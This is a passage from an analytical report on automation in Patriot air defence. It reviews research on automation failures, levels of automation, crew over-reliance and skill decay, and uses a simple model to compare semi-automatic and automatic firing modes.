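In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their earlier conclusions. They added data from two more test scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave the analysis a power of 0.94. They again found no effect of automation on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). This answers the complaint about sample size well, although power depends on the size of effect the researchers want to detect. A high *p* value also doesn't prove that there is no effect.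 Bayesian methods would suit this dispute better, because they can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over a stated alternative.

Crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first they had reason to expect another. The researchers reply that the task was still not easy, since some crews found the block-valve solution late and others never found it. But the repetition removed much of the surprise, which is a large part of the problem for a crew whose computer makes its first serious error after months without one.

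The experiment is therefore a good reason not to assume that trained crews always cope worse with failures as automation increases, but it is a poor test of how they respond when a machine presents wrong output as reliable.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a wider exchange. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had used the term "automation failure" too loosely, and that an overly narrow definition excluded the failures that matter in practice. They reviewed three aviation safety events and proposed several categories of failure. The table applies three of these categories to Patriot, with each case placed by judgement from the published accounts.

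| Category | What goes wrong | Patriot example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation breaks down or contains a programming error | The computer that lost precision because it had run too long without a restart |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as built, but with bad data or outside the conditions it was designed for | Radar interference that produced a false missile track before the F/A-18 was lost |
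| Breakdown between people and automation | The system hides what mode it is in, or gives misleading support | The order to bring launchers to ready, if the director didn't realise that the system would fire |

The Tornado's loss also fits the second category, because the computer correctly applied criteria that were far too broad for Iraq.

Fifteen commentaries followed. None defended the usual laboratory practice, in which the automation suddenly stops or makes an error for no reason that participants could discover, but they disagreed about what should replace it. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers another classification, intended to complement the first. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the display shows the crew, since automation can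 work as designed and still lead to an accident.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposes studying failures across whole groups of people and machines. This suits air defence well, because the F/A-18 engagement involved several batteries, a battalion and at least two radars. But a wider definition of automation failure excludes less. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) discusses how the concept reaches its limits as researchers widen the system's boundaries. If every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, nobody can test whether automation makes failures worse.

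The definition affects how to read the 2014 figures. Return-to-manual performance concerns a complete breakdown of the automation. If Patriot's computer stopped altogether, the crew could not follow tracks or steer an interceptor by hand, so the battery would be out of action in either mode. In the failures that led to the 2003 shootdowns, the computer kept running but gave wrong information. The meta-analysis's figure for situation awareness is more relevant to these failures because it included errors such as following bad advice, but it is the weaker of the two results.

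### Two experiments from 2025

Later work supports part of the trade-off. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the two would come too close and, if so, moved one. For the other half, the software found and resolved these conflicts itself. It missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups.

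Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software missed, but they resolved about as many of them, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Students with the highlighting raised more false alarms, which in air defence could mean treating harmless aircraft as threats.

The 12.1-second delay was an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, which an experiment with eight crews would probably have missed. The work in a Patriot shelter is quite different, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but a delay of that length would use up about 6% of the 210 seconds the crew has for the lone aircraft, and it would be longer than the ten seconds available for a single missile.

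A second experiment at the same university, the University of Western Australia, had 192 participants and a single failure. Some participants had only the highlighting, some had only the software that resolved conflicts, and some had both. The results were as follows, compared with people who had only the more automated software when it failed:

- When both were present and only the more automated software failed, people noticed 23.6 seconds sooner, and 8 percentage points fewer missed the failure.
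- When both were present and both failed, 15 percentage points more missed it.
- When people had only the highlighting and it failed, 42 percentage points more missed it.

The last result runs against the lumberjack effect, since the less automated aid led to the more dangerous failure. People seem to have relied on the highlighting to choose where to look. Griffiths and colleagues compared nearly the same two aids and found no such difference in accuracy. One likely reason is that the software in their study failed six times, so participants learned to check the aircraft it had not highlighted. A single failure is the more realistic test because serious errors in air defence are rare.

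For a Patriot crew, this suggests that automating only the assessment doesn't remove the danger, because officers may stop looking at tracks the display doesn't mark as suspicious. The experiment also shows that each of two aids can make up for the other's failure, but only if they don't both fail at once.

### The case against designing by levels

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether designers should think in levels of automation at all. They argue that choosing a level is not a sound way to design a system if nobody can predict how that level will affect a trained crew. They trace the hope of systematically comparing human and machine performance back to 1951, and think researchers will never collect enough data to make the predictions reliable.

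They cite experience in aviation and oil drilling. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had begun with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. After using it, several of them decided that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations, so it makes little sense to call one combination "higher" than another. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

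Designers also have to decide whether a crew deals with many separate automated functions or with one system that coordinates them, and whether one crew member handles the automation alone or everyone sees and hears the instructions it is given. Levels of automation don't cover these questions. Jamieson and Skraaning faced them when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, and found no help in the research on levels. In a Patriot shelter, the second question affects whether anyone besides the officer can notice that the system is in the wrong mode.

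The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) also warns that automation levels developed for cars don't transfer directly to ships. *Human control of AI systems* notes that a change in circumstances can upset an established division of tasks between people and machines.

David Kaber, who helped develop the ten-level scale of 1999, admits that the experimental results are inconsistent but wants to refine the levels rather than abandon them. He considers them useful and the best that researchers can currently offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't justify keeping it.

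They are convincing about prediction, but a level can also be used to record who has authority. Commanders, lawyers and the next shift need to know whether Patriot waits for approval before firing, even if that doesn't predict how well the crew will perform. Levels are much more useful for recording that decision than for making it.

### Mixed initiative and coactive design

Two alternatives start from how people and machines work together. In *mixed initiative*, either the person or the machine can begin an action or take over a task, depending on which is better placed to do it at the time. For example, the computer might start checking an unidentified track against flight plans while the officer is busy, and the officer might take the track back when a radio report comes in. Mixed initiative resembles adaptive automation but gives the machine a more equal role, and the person and machine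 can hand over single pieces of work without changing the level of automation for a whole task.

*Coactive design* means planning how people and machines depend on each other. The designer asks what each side must be able to observe about the other, what it must be able to predict, and how it can direct what the other does. An invented plan for part of a Patriot engagement might begin like this:

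| Job | What the crew needs from the computer | What the computer needs from the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a track | Which criteria the track met, and how closely | Which kinds of missile the enemy is known to have |
| Identifying an aircraft | Which queries it has sent, and which it can't send | Current codes, and reports received by voice |
| Readying a launcher | A warning if the launcher will fire as soon as it is ready | Whether the order is to prepare or to fire |

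Each row corresponds to something that was missing in 2003. None specifies a level of automation, and a designer could supply all of them in either semi-automatic or automatic mode.

Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, compared mixed initiative and coactive design with levels of automation for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Their example was a fighter that works with drones against an enemy's air defences. They expected levels to work best when there are few elements and little changes, because planners can divide the work in advance. They expected mixed initiative and coactive design to do better in complicated, changing situations, because people and machines can adjust to each other.

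Workshops with military officers broadly supported this. For situations with many elements, however, the resulting assessment rated coordination "high" for levels of automation and only "medium" for coactive design, though coactive design had a lower cost. Mixed initiative was also rated "high", with a warning that people and machines might overload each other with exchanges. Stensrud and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that experiments are needed.

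They also warn that mixed initiative, and coactive design even more, may be too reactive for time-critical tasks, at least at first. This is a serious drawback in air defence, because ten seconds is too short to negotiate who does what. Stensrud and colleagues suggest that the three approaches can be combined. A designer could use coactive design to work out what the display must show, let the crew and computer share the identification of slow aircraft flexibly, and fix in advance the level of automation for firing.

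### What carries over to air defence

None of these experiments tested trained air defence crews on a faulty system at different degrees of automation. The finding that more automation helps in routine operation is the safest to apply to these crews, because it is consistent across many tasks and agrees with the simple arithmetic of saturation attacks. It is reasonable to warn that more automation makes failures worse, but how much worse for such crews is unknown.

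The reactor study probably applies better to a lone aircraft than to a ballistic missile. Reactor crews worked on a problem for half an hour or more, and they could keep seeing signs of it because a stuck valve changes the pressures and temperatures on the display. But a mislabelled aircraft may give no further sign that anything is wrong, and an air defence crew may have only seconds to find one.

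The boundary between analysis and choice is little help in choosing between semi-automatic and automatic mode, because the computer goes past analysis in both. It recommends firing in semi-automatic mode and fires by itself in automatic mode. If the boundary is real, it supports a display that shows the evidence without recommending firing, which is a bigger change than switching modes.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on releasing weapons, which comes closer to the choice between the modes. In the partly automated condition, a computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. This favours requiring consent, since it suggests that having to make the last decision keeps people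 more alert. But pilots who respond quickly on a monitoring task may still fail to recognise that the computer has identified the wrong target.

An army could test this directly by having each crew work in both modes and face one convincing false track in each. If the true effect were as large as the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found, the test would need roughly 40 crews, five times as many as in the reactor study, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each crew could be surprised only once, so half the crews would have to meet their first false track in semi-automatic mode and half in automatic mode.

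## Whether crews come to depend on the system over the years

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show how people respond when automation fails, but a Patriot crew may work with its computer for years before the computer makes a serious mistake. Hawley thinks long periods without trouble make crews complacent. Dependence could also grow in other ways, and each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

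Crews can come to depend on the system in three ways. They can grow to trust it too much because nothing goes wrong, though an operator who does so may still be able to judge a track if something makes him look at it closely. Their skill can also fade from lack of practice, and an operator who has lost it will misjudge the track even if he is suspicious. Finally, an army can cut training because the system seems to require less of it, which affects soldiers who have not yet begun to serve. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) divides the problems of supervising automation into loss of situation awareness, which can happen during one quiet shift, and skill decay, which takes much longer.

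Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely. Air defence crews still need their skills as long as armies rely on them to catch the computer's mistakes.

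### Patriot from 1984 to 2003

From 1988 a series of upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Army was at first cautious about automatic mode, but it dropped that caution after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army regarded the campaign as a triumph, though critics later disputed how many Scuds the crews had stopped. Hawley writes that "self-congratulation led to complacency," which in turn led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

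In 1992, while working on a project for the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Hawley wrote a paper on what research had found about people and automation. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but they did not take his advice. The Army later reduced its crews' experience and training.

After the two shootdowns of 2003, Hawley gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley and his colleagues published a version of it in 2005.

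The two wars were twelve years apart, so few of the soldiers at the consoles in 2003 can have been there in 1991. The Army had taught them to trust the system, and most had presumably not come to trust it through long experience. Patriot's history is therefore good evidence that an organisation can become dependent on automation, but it provides little evidence about whether one operator's dependence grows with each year of service.

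### The Army Research Laboratory's causal model

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents could happen. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley's 2007 report sets out the resulting model, which runs roughly as follows:

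1. Designers automated parts of the work without establishing what this left for operators to do, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it.
2. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully cure this, and the warnings didn't reach the crews' training or procedures.
3. After 1991, users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The branch's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."
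4. Training consisted largely of set drills. Crews that performed them well thought they were ready for combat.
5. The Army put inexperienced people in key posts at the battery and the battalion.
6. As a result, crews monitored the system poorly and accepted what it recommended.

Patriot's crews went from operating the system to supervising it in small steps over 25 years, and the Army did not change its training or staffing to match.

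The strongest point in the model's favour is that Hawley gave his warning 11 years before the shootdowns, so the explanation is not only hindsight. But the team started from two disasters and worked backwards. The other American units in the war presumably had much the same culture and training as those that shot down friendly aircraft, so the model can't explain why these particular units failed. Nor can it show how much each link in the chain contributed. To find out, someone would have to compare experienced crews with inexperienced ones, or well-trained crews with badly trained ones. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make and very weak at predicting how many or when.

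### Similar errors in a later test

The Army wrote new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. It also planned to add a fire coordination centre to the battalion's command post, so that two people in a van would no longer have to run an engagement alone. Hawley's team assessed the human side of the operational test.

The test unit trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and completed its scheduled events, but did not reach its performance goals. In the test itself, crews again engaged friendly aircraft. Dropped tracks, lost network connections and other conditions that lead to such errors were also "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

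These results show that better software was not enough. They do not show that dependence had built up over time, since a unit that has not mastered new software will make mistakes anyway. They also help explain why the problem lasted. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the manager responsible has to produce a plan for correcting it, but the evaluators had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands in charge of training. According to Hawley, developers had for years dismissed human errors in tests as training problems to fix later, but nobody fixed most of them.

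By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, increased oversight of decisions to fire, and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Trainees learned to query the system to check a track's classification and identity. However, courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. In tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

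Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This also applies in semi-automatic mode if the crew approves everything the system recommends. His account is nine years old, and current crews may be better or worse.

### What soldiers said in 2019

If overreliance is still a serious problem, we might expect the people who work with Patriot to say so. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. The results leave out three participants. A score of 8 means a soldier ranked the problem as the most harmful.

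| Problem | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 | 2.0 |
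| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Doing two jobs at once | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Most soldiers weren't worried about automation bias because their training had constantly stressed how serious its consequences could be. This suggests the reforms after 2003 had some effect, but it could also mean that soldiers had learned what to say when asked. People who accept a machine's advice too readily may not know they do it, and nobody tested whether these soldiers could catch a false track.

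The ranking is also relative, so a low score for automation bias means only that a soldier considered other problems worse, and some of those problems lead to automation bias. An operator who doesn't understand how a maintenance fault affects the radar has no reason to question the track that the fault produces. Drzymala and colleagues conclude that automation bias can come from a lack of knowledge as well as from a habit of agreeing uncritically. If so, the problems at the top of the table partly overlap with the automation bias at the bottom.

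Soldiers disagreed more about automation bias than about anything else on the list. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on the system, were more concerned about it than the other groups. Highly experienced soldiers also warned that operators could still rely too much on the system for things other than the decision to fire, and that vigilance could fade during long periods at the console. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, but trust doesn't appear to rise steadily with years of service. Long experience may make some soldiers complacent and teach others where the system goes wrong.

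Soldiers also said that they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployments, when they had time and access to the equipment. So although quiet months could make an operator complacent, he can also use them to study and learn more about the system.

### Familiarity with AI and the willingness to follow it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, offer some evidence that the relationship between experience and reliance is not linear. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the advice was correct varied at random.

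Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance that a person would change an answer after the AI's advice was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but further knowledge seems to make them more selective.

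That would fit the warrant officers' greater concern about automation bias. It would also be a reason to worry about a short basic course that teaches soldiers what the system can do but not how it fails. But there are several reasons not to apply the curve directly to a Patriot crew:

- The participants were members of the public with five practice rounds behind them.
- Knowing about AI in general is not the same as having worked with one system for years.
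- The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone changes.
- Few people were at the upper end of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86.

Changing an answer to follow the AI was not necessarily a mistake, since the AI was often right. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in the practice rounds and counted how often they corrected a wrong answer on good advice or gave up a right answer on bad advice. Corrections made up about half of these changes among people with the least background in AI, and nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowledge of AI apparently helped them judge when to follow its advice.

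Less skilled people also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got no practice rounds right did so over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. If the same holds for soldiers, fading skill and growing trust could reinforce each other, because an operator who doubts his own judgement has more reason to accept the computer's.

### Evidence of skill loss from medicine

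Nobody has published measurements of how well air defence operators judge tracks before and after years with an automated system. The closest recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and researchers can then check how many growths the same doctors find without it.

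Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews how AI affects doctors' reasoning. One of the nine main studies he assesses measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. It covered 19 endoscopists in Poland and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the software came into routine use. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

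A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

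| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. Once the software was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group still seemed to have gained something, but that gain almost disappeared after the researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

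The Norwegian trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real loss. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by about 27%. In Norway, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise for the experienced doctors, and from a 21% fall to a 34% rise for the others. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is quite possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

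AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later had better results. With so few people, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

This work applies only partly to Patriot crews. In both jobs a person searches a display with the help of software that marks what deserves attention. But the doctors kept moving the camera and examining the bowel themselves while the AI was on. They also encountered growths in roughly a third of patients, so they had constant practice. An operator might go an entire posting without seeing a serious classification error. That could make skill fade faster, or many operators may never have had much of it to lose. The Norwegian doctors each did between 69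 and 312 procedures with the software, which is not comparable to years of service. The medical evidence shows that skill loss is possible but not inevitable, and does not establish how quickly it would happen in air defence.

### How the best level could change in three years

Even without a measured rate of decline, a simple model can show when decline would matter. It adds the lives lost because the system fires too late to those lost because the crew fails to catch a wrong shot:

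expected loss = N × M × r + W × F × (1 − q)

N is the number of real missiles in an attack, and W is the number of friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles. As before, M is the number of people at risk from each missile, F is the number on each aircraft, and r is the share of missiles that get through because of delay. The catch rate, q, is the share of wrong shots that the crew stops.

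Suppose an attack includes 100 missiles, each of which would kill five people, and the computer mislabels five aircraft carrying an average of ten people each. All these numbers are invented. In semi-automatic mode, delay lets 2% of the missiles through, while in automatic mode none get through. New crews catch 80% of the computer's errors in semi-automatic mode and 70% in automatic mode. The catch rate then shrinks each year, by a twentieth in semi-automatic mode and by a fifth in automatic mode, where crews practise less.

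| Years of service | Catch rate, semi-automatic | Expected deaths | Catch rate, automatic | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20.0 | 70% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 76% | 22.0 | 56% | 22.0 |
| 2 | 72% | 23.9 | 45% | 27.6 |
| 3 | 69% | 25.7 | 36% | 32.1 |

Automatic mode is better on the first day, the two modes are equal after a year, and semi-automatic mode is clearly better after three years. A commander who tested only new crews would choose automatic mode. If the attack were equally likely to come at any time in the three years, semi-automatic mode would lead to slightly fewer expected deaths, 22.9 against 24.5 for automatic mode.

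Delay in semi-automatic mode always leads to ten deaths, while wrong labels put 50 people at risk. Semi-automatic mode therefore saves more lives than automatic mode only when its catch rate is more than 20 percentage points higher. The gap in catch rates starts at ten points and grows to 33.

These results depend on the assumptions. If the computer mislabelled only two aircraft, automatic mode would still be better after three years, with 12.8 expected deaths against 16.3. Decline matters much less when few friendly aircraft are in the sky. If good training slowed the decline in automatic mode to a twentieth a year, the expected deaths after three years would be 20.0, and automatic mode would be better throughout. An army that can keep its crews sharp therefore has less reason to require consent out of concern that they will come to depend on the system.

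Suppose instead that cuts in training lower both starting catch rates by 20 points, to 60% and 50%. Expected deaths on the first day rise to 30 in semi-automatic mode and 25 in automatic mode. Automatic mode still has five fewer expected deaths, so a commander who only compared the modes would not notice that both had become more dangerous.

The assumption that catch rates fall faster in automatic mode is the point in dispute, and nobody has tested it on air defence crews. Catch rates may also rise before they fall, because soldiers say they learn a lot on deployment.

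### What could keep the catch rate up

Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to manage overreliance because they control their own testing, doctrine and training. The most obvious remedy is regular manual practice. A crew can't steer an interceptor by hand, but in a simulator it can identify tracks without seeing the computer's labels. This should slow the loss of skill but would do less to reduce excessive trust, since an operator who judges tracks well without the labels may still accept them unchecked when they return.

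Drills with planted system errors address trust more directly. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warn that rehearsing the errors of 2003 is not enough, because the next war will bring different ones. They say routine expertise is enough when things are what they seem, but crews need adaptive expertise when they are not. The entry-level certificate for Patriot crews, which soldiers described as a "learners permit", covers only routine expertise.

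A training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, because they start to recognise it. A crew that drilled once a week would need about 18 different scenarios a year. The crew may learn little from a drill unless someone explains afterwards why its decision was right or wrong.

Planted errors carry risks. If every drill contains a false missile, crews may become too suspicious and hesitate over real ones, so many drills should contain no error. A false track should never appear on a battery that is on duty, because the crew might fire at it or later mistake a real attack for a drill. This restriction makes it hard to test vigilance during long monitoring shifts, when it is most likely to fail, because soldiers rarely do such shifts except on deployment. Units could instead run a drill at the end of a long shift in a simulator, though few could spare the time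 often.

Longer postings would give soldiers time to become good at the job, but probably only if they include regular drills with feedback. Hawley and Mares cite a rule of thumb that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. The Army's course of almost 20 weeks for the soldier who launches the missiles comes to about 800 hours at 40 hours a week, less than a sixth of that. At ten hours a week of practice with feedback, the rest would take about eight years. Uneventful hours at the console give no feedback, so a long posting without drills could add more to complacency than to skill.

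Judging any of these remedies requires measuring over time how often crews catch the system's errors. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. They tried the measure only in a computer simulation. An air defence unit could combine such a test with a second one that plants wrong labels. If a crew identifies 90% of tracks correctly without labels but catches only half of the wrong labels in the second test, it probably trusts the system too much. If it does badly on both tests, it needs more skill.

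One crew's results would be too few to measure its catch rate precisely. A crew that catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, an army would need about 93 planted errors each time it ran the test. A battalion with 18 crews could reach that number by giving each crew five or six. The battalion would also have to count how many real missiles its crews refuse to engage, because a crew that refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

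Someone also has to act on the results. Before 2003, the Army already knew from its tests that Patriot misclassified tracks, and in 2006 it knew that its training fell short. Detecting a fall in the catch rate will change little unless the commands responsible for training must then produce a plan, as the manager responsible for the equipment already must when a radar is faulty.
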